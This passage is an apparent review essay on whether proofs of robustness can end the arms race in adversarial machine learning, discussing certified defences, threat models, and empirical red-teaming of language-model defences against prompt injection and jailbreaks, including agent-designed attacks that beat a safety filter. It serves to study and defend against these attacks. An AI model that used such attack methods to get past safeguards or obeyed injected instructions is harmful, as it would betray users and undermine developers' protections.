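# Whether provable security guarantees can end the arms race between attack and defence in machine learning, and the limits of threat models

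## The claim that proofs end the arms race

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers make machine-learning systems fail and how to stop them. For much of its history, one group of researchers has published a defence, another has published an attack that defeats it, and a new defence has followed. Since about 2017, some researchers have proposed to escape this cycle by proving that no attack of a stated kind can succeed against a system, instead of reporting that the system withstood every attack they tried.

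Perhaps the shortest version of the argument is in *Provably Secure Machine Learning* (Steinhardt, 2017), a talk that Jacob Steinhardt, then a computer scientist at Stanford University, gave at a US Army Research Office workshop that September. On his first slide, he wrote that attackers often have more motivation or resources than defenders, and that heuristic defences, which rest on tests rather than proofs, lead to an arms race. He then claimed that "Proofs break the arms race, provide absolute security", and added underneath, "for a given threat model...". The qualification is slightly at odds with the claim, since security that depends on a threat model is not absolute in the ordinary sense.

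His next slide listed seven attack and defence papers from 2014 to 2017, the last with the comment "a secure network, finally??". At the bottom he wrote "1 proof = 3 years of research". Presumably he meant that one proof at the start would have saved the field three years of proposing and breaking defences.

### The vocabulary of the argument

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a neural network that labels a scanned digit with a number from 0 to 9. The network receives the scan as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. It computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score.

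An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) gives the standard example, in which adding a faint, carefully calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda makes the network classify it as a gibbon with high confidence. The change need not be faint. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term, prefers a definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) includes a phone picture he took of an apple in a mesh bag, a setting he had deliberately sought out. A leading vision model tagged the picture only as "material".

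A heuristic defence is supported by tests against known attacks, not by a proof. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, for example, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) gave a classifier one extra class and trained it to put adversarial examples there. This worked more than 80% of the time on two of their three datasets. In a footnote to the abstract, they concede that attacks based on optimisation get past the detector, though these attacks need more computation.

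An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence. Suppose a defence hides the model's gradient, which shows which small changes to an input would push the model towards a mistake. An attacker who knows this can train a similar model with a usable gradient, build adversarial examples for that model, and use them against the defended one.

Most of the early proofs concern norm balls. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input, and the norm is the rule for measuring that distance. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one number in the input, while the l2 norm is the straight-line distance. If the input is a standard 28-by-28 scan of a 7, with pixels running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around it contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 0.1. All 784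 pixels may change at once, and if each changes by the full 0.1, the l2 distance is 2.8.

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can observe. A common one in this literature describes an attacker who wants any misclassification, fully knows the network, and may replace an image with anything in the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around it. The adversary class is the set of all attacks that a threat model allows.

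A certificate is a proof, for one input or one trained model, that no member of the adversary class can cause a stated failure. Steinhardt stated the goal for a single input: given a classifier f and an input x, show that there is no x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x), where ε is the attack radius. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) did something similar for a whole test set, using a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 4.2% of the unaltered test images, and they certified that no l-infinity attack of radius 0.1 could raise its error above 35%. Its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly with a certificate, was therefore about 65%. Working on the same problem at the same time, Wong and Kolter (2017) used a different method and a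 deeper network in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, and lowered the error bound to 5.8%.

### How a proof differs from a list of failed attacks

The case for certificates starts from a limit of testing. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) argue that an engineer who finds n inputs that make a system fail has shown only that at least n such inputs exist, whereas security requires showing that at most n exist. More testing can raise the lower bound but cannot supply the upper one, because an attacker can send an input that nobody tested.

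A certificate supplies the upper bound. Write m(x′) for the margin at an input x′, that is, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class. The attacker wins if the margin is positive. Let A be any attacker who must stay inside the ball around x, and let A(x) be the input this attacker sends. Then, in the form Raghunathan and colleagues use,

m(A(x)) ≤ (largest value of m anywhere in the ball) ≤ U(x),

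where U(x) is a number that the defender can actually compute. The first inequality holds because A(x) is one of the points in the ball, and no point can exceed the maximum. The second holds if the defender has done the mathematics correctly. When U(x) comes out below zero, A fails, and so does everyone else who must stay inside the ball.

This chain does not depend on the attacker's computing power. An attacker with a thousand times more of it can search the ball more thoroughly and get closer to the maximum, but cannot exceed it. Keeping the network secret doesn't matter either, since the inequality already allows for an attacker who knows every parameter. Wong and Kolter propose guarantees of this kind as one way to harden classifiers in high-stakes systems. A single successful deception may do great harm there, so they regard attackers as the de facto winners of the arms race as it had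 been conducted.

It is hard to find a U(x) that is both computable and low enough to be useful. In the MNIST example, the true worst-case error lies between the error that the best known attack causes and the certified bound of 35%. An attack that achieves 35% may not exist.

### Others who made the claim

Grosse and colleagues make an argument similar to Steinhardt's in a section of their detection paper titled "Preventing the arms race". They observe that no defence in machine-learning security guarantees resilience to future attacks. Privacy research, they point out, has such a guarantee in differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a computation's output can reveal about any one person's record and holds against every hypothetical adversary. They conclude that only mechanisms with a proof of security, in a model as expressive as that one, may break the race. However,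 they say a proof for their own detector would be intrinsically hard to get, and they return to testing it.

Goodfellow and Papernot had drawn the same comparison in February 2017, when they likened existing defences to whack-a-mole because they close some vulnerabilities and leave others open. They added cryptography as a second field where the defender seems to have the advantage. Given reasonable assumptions, including that the programmers have implemented the algorithm correctly, a sender can reliably transmit a message that an eavesdropper cannot read. Goodfellow and Papernot left open whether machine learning would resemble cryptography or physical conflict, where they thought the attacker had the advantage.

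Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) soon brought this hope to a wider audience in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. To end the arms race, they recommend building more tools for verifying models, and they suggest that such tools could eventually give defenders a fundamental advantage.

Raghunathan and colleagues ask in the abstract of their MNIST paper, "Can we somehow end this arms race?" Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) are slightly more cautious in the follow-up, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, where they call certified defences "one promise of ending the arms race".

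By 2019 the claim had appeared in a corporate headline, Microsoft's *Provable guarantees come to the rescue to break attack-defense cycle*. The article presents a training method that builds on randomised smoothing, a technique that replaces a network with an average of its answers over many noisy copies of the input. The method also trains the network on adversarial examples, such as a slightly modified picture of a cat that the network takes for a dog. There are infinitely many small modifications, so the researchers search for these examples with gradient descent. The guarantee comes from the smoothing, since adversarial training provides none by itself. The researchers report higher certified accuracy than earlier work at every radius they plotted, on two standard image collections. They also say that every robust training method of the time dealt only with small perturbations, and that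 at very high resolution an attacker could still fool a network by modifying a few pixels.

The most ambitious version of the claim extends to superintelligent adversaries. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof would constrain even these, because no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They want hardware that will not run any program without a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. They do not expect most of those programs to be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily.

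*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes the same argument about language-model agents, which read text and then act on it. It says that heuristic defences in the prompt carry no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which is a reason to build isolation into the agent's design instead.

### The argument in five premises

The slogan leaves steps out. To get from a theorem about a classifier to the end of an arms race, one needs all of the following:

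1. Heuristic defences lose to attackers with more resources.
2. A proof holds against every attack in a stated class, whatever the attacker spends.
3. The class can be drawn to include the attacks that matter.
4. The running system meets the proof's assumptions.
5. The guarantee is affordable, and attackers whom it shuts out do not simply go elsewhere.

The premise about resources is a generalisation from experience, and evidence is still accumulating. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a case where the attacker's effort is easy to measure by the number of attempts. The attack was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language-model agent reads, and the agent follows them. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten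 and 63.0% with a hundred.

By contrast, a proof covers its whole class as a matter of logic. This follows from the chain of inequalities above, or from its equivalent in another kind of proof.

The fourth premise links the mathematics to the deployed system. A theorem about a network concerns an idealised object, but what people deploy is a program. Steinhardt listed the absence of implementation bugs as one of three things worth proving, alongside security against altered inputs and security against altered training data. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) holds that proof is the only route to assurance of safety, but that the guarantee reaches the deployed system only under four conditions, none of which the proof establishes. Three of them apply to any proof in mathematics, including the condition that the verifier, the program that checks the proof, accepts only genuine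 derivations in its formal theory. The remaining condition is that the formal schema is adequate. The paper does not treat this as a background assumption, because an adversary will test it on the deployed system.

The amount of computation that proofs require was already a concern at the 2017 workshop. In his talk *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, Goodfellow (2017) noted that one can prove there are no adversarial examples near a given point, but that the methods scale badly to large models. In the slides for the next talk, Steinhardt reported that one exact method took between one second and four hours per check on networks of 300 nodes. Eight years later, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) still describes provable defences as often impractical because they need so much computation. The other half of the fifth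 premise concerns how attackers behave. An arms race ends when attackers give up, but a thief who can no longer fool a face-recognition lock may break in through a window instead.

The remaining premise is about drawing the class, and Steinhardt publicly doubted it on the day he made the argument. On his last slide before the acknowledgements, he asked "Are we verifying the right thing?" He called l-infinity perturbations arbitrary and pointed out that a model can have a low error rate over a test set and still behave badly on specific inputs. He then asked how to specify the goals people really have, and gave three that don't concern the distance between two lists of numbers: that my car won't crash, that my newsfeed won't spread propaganda, and that my trading algorithm won't lose money.

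## Why defences without proofs keep being broken

The first premise, that heuristic defences lose to attackers with more resources, treats four different advantages as one, and only the last concerns resources in the ordinary sense. Attackers can see the finished defence, because the defender has to commit to a design before knowing which attack will come. They need to succeed only once, whereas the defender has to stop every attempt. They can usually try again after a failure. They may also be able to put more computing power or skilled labour into finding an attack.

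Even when both sides have the same budget, the attacker moves second and needs only one success. Whether the attacker can keep retrying depends on the system. In their survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) distinguish attackers who can query a model indefinitely from those who get a limited number of queries. A bank that locks an account after three wrong PINs imposes such a limit without proving anything. Many machine-learning systems have no equivalent, so an attacker with a modest budget can still make many attempts.

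### The two sides' problems in complexity theory

There is a mathematical version of the advantage of needing only one success. Marro, in *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, a thesis at the University of Bologna, compares the problems that the two sides have to solve. Leaving out the requirement that the defended model must also be accurate, they are:

- Attacker: given a classifier f and an input x, find an x′ in the norm ball around x with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
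- Defender: find parameters θ such that f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x) for every x′ in the ball.

An attacker can check a candidate solution by running the classifier once. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form the class NP, and Marro proves that attacking is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in that class. A defender cannot check candidate parameters as quickly, because they must rule out every x′ in the ball. Marro proves that finding a robust model is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class one level above NP that computer scientists generally believe to be strictly harder. If they are right, a defender with the same computing power as an attacker would still face a harder problem.

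These results concern the hardest instances, so they are a poor guide to how hard either task is in practice. Simple algorithms that need little compute routinely find adversarial examples for image classifiers, even though NP-complete problems are supposed to be difficult. The theory gives a reason to expect the defender to be behind, but it does not measure how far.

Marro also proposes a way to let the defender move after the attacker. The defender runs an attack on each incoming input to estimate its distance from the nearest input that the model would classify differently. A small distance shows that the model's answer is fragile there. Running this check with an exact attack is NP-complete, while fooling it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, so the attacker, rather than the defender, now has the harder problem. The exact check is too slow for large networks. On six small networks, faster heuristic attacks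 overestimated the true distance by only 2% to 5% on average, but the guarantee no longer applies once the defender relies on an estimate.

### Image classifiers

Most of the early broken defences protected image classifiers. Defensive distillation trained a second network to imitate the first network's softened outputs, and attackers broke it by adjusting existing techniques. Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. The following year, Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye examined defences from ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and found that most gave a false sense of security. These defences made gradients hard to use, which an adaptive attacker can get around.

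Marro lists several later defences that were also broken, along with early attempts to combine defences. The attackers typically made small changes to known methods and did not need more resources than the defenders. Their decisive advantage was that they could examine a defence before attacking it.

Adversarial training is an important exception. It comes without a proof and reduces accuracy somewhat, but it has remained consistently effective. It works much better when the defender keeps searching for new adversarial examples against the current model throughout training than when the defender trains on a fixed collection of old ones. The continued search in effect takes the model through many rounds of attack and defence before it is published.

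### Twelve defences for language models

The largest single test of the premise is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a collaboration that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team attacked twelve recent defences for language models, some meant to stop prompt injection and others meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic attack program that took no account of the defence.

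Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks in four ways: following the model's gradients, training an attacking model by reinforcement learning, having a language model repeatedly revise its most promising attempts, and relying on people. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The table gives the main automated results.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
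|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Sets trusted text apart with special markers | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
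| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input makes a model fail to repeat a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, but the adaptive attack reached 96% on a subset of the same benchmark. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

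The test of MELON nearly isolates how much an attacker gains from seeing the defence. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when given the paper and the implementation, so most of its success did not depend on that information. The paper that introduced MELON has "provable defense" in its title, but its proof cannot cover an attacker who knows about the second run and writes text that has a different effect in each run.

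To test human attackers, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and contestants beat all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. This comparison favours the humans, because it counts hundreds of people as one attacker and gives the search a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

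Success also varied with the underlying model. The search succeeded in every scenario against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 75% of scenarios against an undefended GPT-5 Mini. Adding Spotlighting to GPT-5 Mini lowered this to 47%. The researchers believe a larger budget would raise these numbers too, which is plausible given their other results, but they did not test it.

### AI agents that design the attacks

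The advantage in spending has changed since then, because AI can now do much of the skilled work. *Claudini*, a paper from March 2026, reports an experiment in which AI agents with access to more than 30 published methods designed new attack algorithms. Every attack in the final comparison had the same computing budget. Against an OpenAI model that serves as a safety filter, the best agent-designed attack succeeded with 80% of a set of dangerous queries on topics such as chemical and biological weapons, compared with 48% for the best published method. Against a version of MetaSecAlign, the agents' best method succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.

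The attacks had equal computing power, so the gain came from better search. It did not come from more tuning either, since in the MetaSecAlign comparison the agent ran only 100 experiments in all, while a conventional tuning program had 100 trials on each of 25 published methods. The agents mostly recombined existing ideas, and they did much worse without the library of earlier methods. Still, a defender who measured robustness with the best published attack would have badly overestimated it, and discovering this no longer required a team of specialists. However, *Claudini* cites an earlier benchmark of 75 defences for image classifiers, where the best agents reached 75% success on defences written as exercises but only 21% on real ones.

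In November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that they had used 16 cooperating agents to look for prompt injections in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. Attacks collected from human contests had a measured success rate below 1% against recent Gemini models. In each scenario, the agents tried to make the target model take some action unrelated to the user's request, though not necessarily a harmful one.

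The study's strongest target was Gemini 4 Argon. When three weaker Gemini models attacked it, it resisted for 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios, so a developer who had tested only with those models would have reported a perfect score. When Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, the target resisted in 87 scenarios after the same number of attempts, and in 66 after the full 320. The first drop comes from a more capable attacker and the second from more attempts, so the study measures separately two things that "resources" would combine.

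The other targets did worse against the strongest attacker at full budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10% of scenarios, and three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted in 1%. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's usual external filters, so the figures apply to the models alone, not to Google's products. In a smaller test of an older Gemini model with its filters on, a different attacking model succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries.

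### What a hundred attempts add

The Claude Opus 4.5 figures show the effect of retries most clearly, rising from 4.7% for one attempt to 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* wrongly attributes these figures to a coding test. They appeared in a chart in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. Willison (2025) transcribed the chart on the day of release in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* links the figures to a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

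That benchmark, which Anthropic describes in the model's system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model), measures attacks on models that use tools. Thousands of expert attackers had contributed attacks to a public arena, and Gray Swan selected ones that worked on several models. In the separate coding test, an adaptive attack program succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200, when the model used extended thinking.

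If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If attempts were independent, p = 0.047 would give a success rate of 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are 33.6%, which is slightly lower, and 63.0%, which is far lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro shows the same pattern with higher success rates. According to the chart, attackers succeeded against it 12.5% of the time with one attempt, 60.7% with ten and 92.0% with a hundred, whereas independence would give 74% for ten and practically 100% for a hundred.

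The most likely explanation is that some cases in the benchmark are harder to attack than others. An attacker who has failed ten times is probably facing one of the harder cases, so the eleventh attempt is less likely to succeed than the first. This fits the drop in the success rate, which was about 0.65% per attempt between the tenth and the hundredth attempt, roughly a seventh of the rate for first attempts. Over that range, the share of cases in which the defence had held fell from 66.4% to 37.0%.

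A hundred failed attacks on a case don't show that it is immune, because the success rates in the chart fit two explanations almost equally well. In the first, 63% of cases are vulnerable, with each attempt succeeding 7.5% of the time, and the other 37% are immune. This gives success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. In the second, no case is immune, but an attempt works 7.9% of the time in 59% of cases and only 0.1% of the time in the other 41%. This gives 4.7%, 33.5% and 62.9%. After a thousand attempts, the success rate would still be 63% under the first explanation but 85% under the second. A certificate for the remaining cases would settle which explanation is right.

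Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, model a defence that detects and refuses malicious requests, and an automated attacker that uses a second model to judge which attempts look promising. In their model, the attacker's chance of success can approach certainty as the number of attempts grows, even if the attempts are not independent, provided that the chance of finding another promising candidate does not shrink towards zero. Opus 4.5's falling success rate does not show whether this condition holds, since a rate can fall a long way and then level off above zero.

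Soosahabi and Namsani propose answering attacks with something harmless that looks like success, so that the attacker's judging model picks the wrong candidates. A plain refusal would reveal that the attempt had failed. In their tests with three existing attack programs, this defence nearly eliminated successful attacks. It would be less effective against an attacker who can see directly whether the attack worked, for instance because the stolen email arrives, and they exclude that situation from their threat model.

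The Gray Swan figures may also understate what a determined attacker could do, because the attacks came from a pool that people had built against many models. Anthropic acknowledges this and expects attackers with time to work on a model's specific weaknesses to do better.

### When raising the attacker's cost is enough

So far, a defence has counted as broken if an attacker can get through it even once. That standard is right where one success is a disaster, but it can be too strict elsewhere. Spam filters let some spam through, for example, but each message does little harm and people keep using the filters. When the harm from a successful attack is limited, the defender may care about how many attacks succeed and how much effort each one takes, and a heuristic defence can improve both.

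MELON did this in the human contest. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode, 11.1% of submissions to one challenge succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. At those rates, an attacker would need about 9 submissions on average for one success without MELON and about 250 with it. If a submission costs a dollar of someone's time and a success is worth $100, the attack is profitable without MELON and loses money with it. MELON would therefore stop this attacker, even though it is broken by the standard of the previous sections.

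Most of the automated results are less favourable. Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13 queries to first succeed against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting only the scenarios where they succeeded. The median was 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON, and 46 with PIGuard. These increases would barely hinder a program that can make hundreds of queries. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The researchers still regard detectors as useful, if limited, because detectors are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated attacks.

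Another weakness of the economic argument is that attackers can reuse what they find. Anthropic notes that one malicious text on a public web page could compromise any agent that reads it. The attacker then has to search only once to profit from every victim. If the search takes 250 submissions and the attack reaches a thousand victims, that is one submission for every four victims. A bound on losses protects the defender only if it covers the total, including losses from copies of the attack, and if someone notices the attack and responds before it spreads.

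Some heuristics have also held up well in tests. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards for its browser agent cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, with 100 attempts per test environment. For a later model, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. A user of such an agent is much safer than one who used the systems of 2025.

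An attack success rate of zero applies only to the model and attacker tested, so it may not last. Attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had a 0.0% success rate after 200 attempts in tests where the agent operated a computer, and Anthropic responded that it would develop stronger attacks. For the next version, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported a rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts in a similar setting, or 57.1% with safeguards. Either the attack had improved or the new model was weaker in this respect, but the published numbers do not show which.

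### Whether the broken defences are a fair sample

The share of defences broken in these papers is an unreliable estimate of the share of all defences that attackers can break. Researchers choose what to attack, and a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one, so the literature may contain little record of a defence that several competent people tried and failed to break. There is also a bias in the other direction, since many defences count as unbroken only because they have never faced a serious adaptive attack.

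Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques, but they left one important group out of their automated tests. In this group, the agent settles its plan of action before it reads any untrusted text, so the text cannot add new steps. The researchers skipped these designs because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They say such designs suit a limited set of tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. They recommend testing them on scenarios where the plan depends on what the agent reads.

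This omission matters for the premise. Ten of the twelve defences try to make a model recognise or resist malicious text, or use a second model to do so, and the other two look for signs that the text has changed a model's behaviour. All twelve depend on a model responding correctly to inputs an attacker has chosen. The evidence against these defences is very strong, and includes cases where the attacker had no more computing power than earlier attackers and others where the attacker knew nothing about the defence. It is much weaker evidence about defences that limit what an agent may do, one of which held in the small adaptive test that *Adaptive Evaluation* reports.

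More resources help attackers, as the agent swarms show, but attackers broke most of these defences without needing a larger budget than the defenders, so equal budgets would not have saved them. A defence can last without a proof, as adversarial training has for years, but the defender has no way to know how long it will last.

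## What a threat model states and how it limits a proof

A proof can assure a defender that a defence will last, but only against the attacks its threat model covers. In *SoK*, an early survey of machine-learning security, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) say that security is measured against the goals and capabilities of particular adversaries. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with no constraints could defeat the defence by flipping bits in the network's stored parameters.

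### The parts of a threat model

A threat model has five parts. The table fills them in for two spammers who want to get past an email filter.

| Part | A weak spammer | A stronger spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver one particular advertisement | Deliver any advertisement |
| Knowledge | The general type of filter | Every parameter of the filter |
| Permitted actions | Misspell up to three words | Write any text that contains the link |
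| Observations | None | Whether each message reaches the inbox |
| Computing budget | An hour on a laptop | Unlimited |

The second spammer's goal counts as stronger because more outcomes satisfy it, which leaves the defender with more to prevent.

Carlini and colleagues use only three headings: goals, knowledge and capabilities. Observations and computing budget deserve their own rows because a guarantee can depend entirely on either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and adds the type of learning method and the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. Its taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covers evasion (altering inputs to a trained model), data poisoning, privacy breaches and abuse. NIST intends it as a common language for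 later standards. Such a taxonomy helps defenders notice kinds of attacker they had forgotten, but they still have to decide which kinds their own system will face.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they received.

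### What the defender commits to

Most of the guarantees in this field have the same form:

for every attack a in A, system S keeps property P.

A is the adversary class. The words "for every" mean that the guarantee must cover every attack in A, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. A must also be defined precisely enough for a mathematical proof. "Any email that a person would recognise as an advertisement" is a sensible class for a spam filter, but nobody knows how to prove anything about all of its members.

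S is one particular system. For the digit classifiers described earlier, S is a network with fixed parameters, so retraining the network produces a different S that needs a new proof. The defender also has to assume that the deployed system behaves like the S in the theorem.

P is the specification, which defines what counts as a failure. It can be wrong even when the attacker's abilities are clear. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, gives the example of Markup, a picture-cropping tool that Google released with a version of Android in 2018. In 2023, researchers found that the cropped-out part was still in the file, so someone who had cropped a credit card number out of a photograph might have shared it anyway. A specification that the picture displays only the selected area would miss this failure, because users needed the file itself to contain only that area.

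In practice it can be unclear whether a failure lies in the property, the threat model or the model of the system. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, including a proof that information cannot flow where the security policy forbids it. A few years after that proof, researchers published Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors run instructions ahead of time and infers secrets from small differences in how long a computation takes. Böhme describes this as a missing property, because the kernel's running time should not have depended on secrets. One could equally describe it as a gap in the threat model, which did not include an attacker who could measure time, or as a simplification in the model of the hardware. Which description one chooses matters little as long as someone checks all three.

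A threat model also differs from a risk estimate because it contains no probabilities. The computer scientist Butler Lampson defined the risk of loss as the cost of recovering from a loss times its probability. Two companies could use the same certified classifier under the same threat model and face very different risks if one has many motivated attackers and the other has none. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a calculation that combines a threat model with the probability of an attack. One defended image classifier made more mistakes than an undefended one on ordinary images and fewer on attacked images. It was the better choice only if an attacker of the assumed kind was present at least 7.1% of the time, and a proof about the classifier cannot establish how often such an attacker is present.

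### Larger and smaller classes

If every attack in class B is also in class A, a proof of robustness against A also covers B. For example, an attacker who knows the network's parameters can ignore them and do anything that an attacker without them can do. Robustness against the informed attacker therefore implies robustness against the uninformed one, but the reverse does not hold.

An attacker with full knowledge of a defence can do anything an attacker with none can, and Gilmer and colleagues use this fact to check experiments. Some papers reported that their defence held up better against attackers with full knowledge than against attackers with none. That cannot be true of the best possible attacks, so the researchers who tested those defences must have used a poor attack in the full-knowledge setting, perhaps one that got stuck during its search.

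A proof for a class A of attacks gives no information about attacks outside A. A network with a certificate for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel may fail at 0.11, or it may hold up to 0.3. Two classes can also overlap without either containing the other, as norm balls in different norms often do. Carlini and colleagues draw a rule for attackers from this. If a defence is claimed to resist changes with an l2 distance of at most 1.5, a successful attack outside that limit is useful research, but it does not break the defence.

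This rule is fair to the researcher who made the claim. Someone whose system has just failed will find it less comforting.

### An attacker who may do anything, or nothing

Suppose an attacker may replace an image with any other image, and the guarantee requires the classifier's answer to stay the same. If the classifier gives two images different answers, the attacker can break the guarantee by replacing one with the other. Only a classifier that gives every image the same answer can meet the guarantee. On a test set with equal numbers of each of the ten digits, such a classifier is right 10% of the time.

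One could change P to require the classifier to label any image correctly. The proof would then need a correct answer for every possible image, including the enormous number that look like static, and a single mistake would refute it.

The difficulty comes from the combination of the inputs an attacker may use and the property to be proved. Some systems can keep a useful property whatever input they receive. For example, if a program that summarises emails has no permission to delete files, no email can make it delete one.

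At the opposite extreme, the attacker must submit the original image unchanged. Every classifier's answer then stays the same, even if the classifier is wrong about every image, so a proof of this is valid but worthless.

Even this attacker can sometimes succeed with what Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack", which means submitting an unaltered image and hoping that the classifier gets it wrong. Against the certified MNIST network that misclassified 4.2% of unaltered digits, this would work about once in 24 attempts. Many defences against small changes make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and so more vulnerable to this attack than an undefended model. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a useful threat model has to lie between the extremes, where neither attackers nor defenders have a practical strategy that always succeeds.

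### Attackers who may ask for encryptions or decryptions

Designers of encryption schemes cannot limit an attacker to small changes, because anyone can send any message over a network. Since the 1980s, they have instead defined security as a game with exact rules about what the attacker may ask for. According to the National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, told a workshop that cryptography progressed only once researchers had formally specified this interaction.

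In the basic game, the defender picks a secret key, and the attacker may then choose messages and receive their encryptions. The attacker next submits two messages of equal length. The defender flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it and returns the result, called the challenge. The attacker may ask for more encryptions before guessing which message it was. A scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time, which is the success rate of blind guessing.

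In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker may also submit any encrypted message except the challenge itself and receive its decryption. Decrypting the challenge would give the answer away. This assumption is reasonable because real systems sometimes leak decryptions in part. For example, a server that returns a special error when a decrypted message has the wrong format reveals something about the message's contents.

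A common type of encryption shows how much the extra permission matters. The sender uses the key k and a nonce n, a number that must never repeat under the same key, to compute a string of random-looking bits F(k, n), the keystream. The encrypted message is

c = m ⊕ F(k, n),

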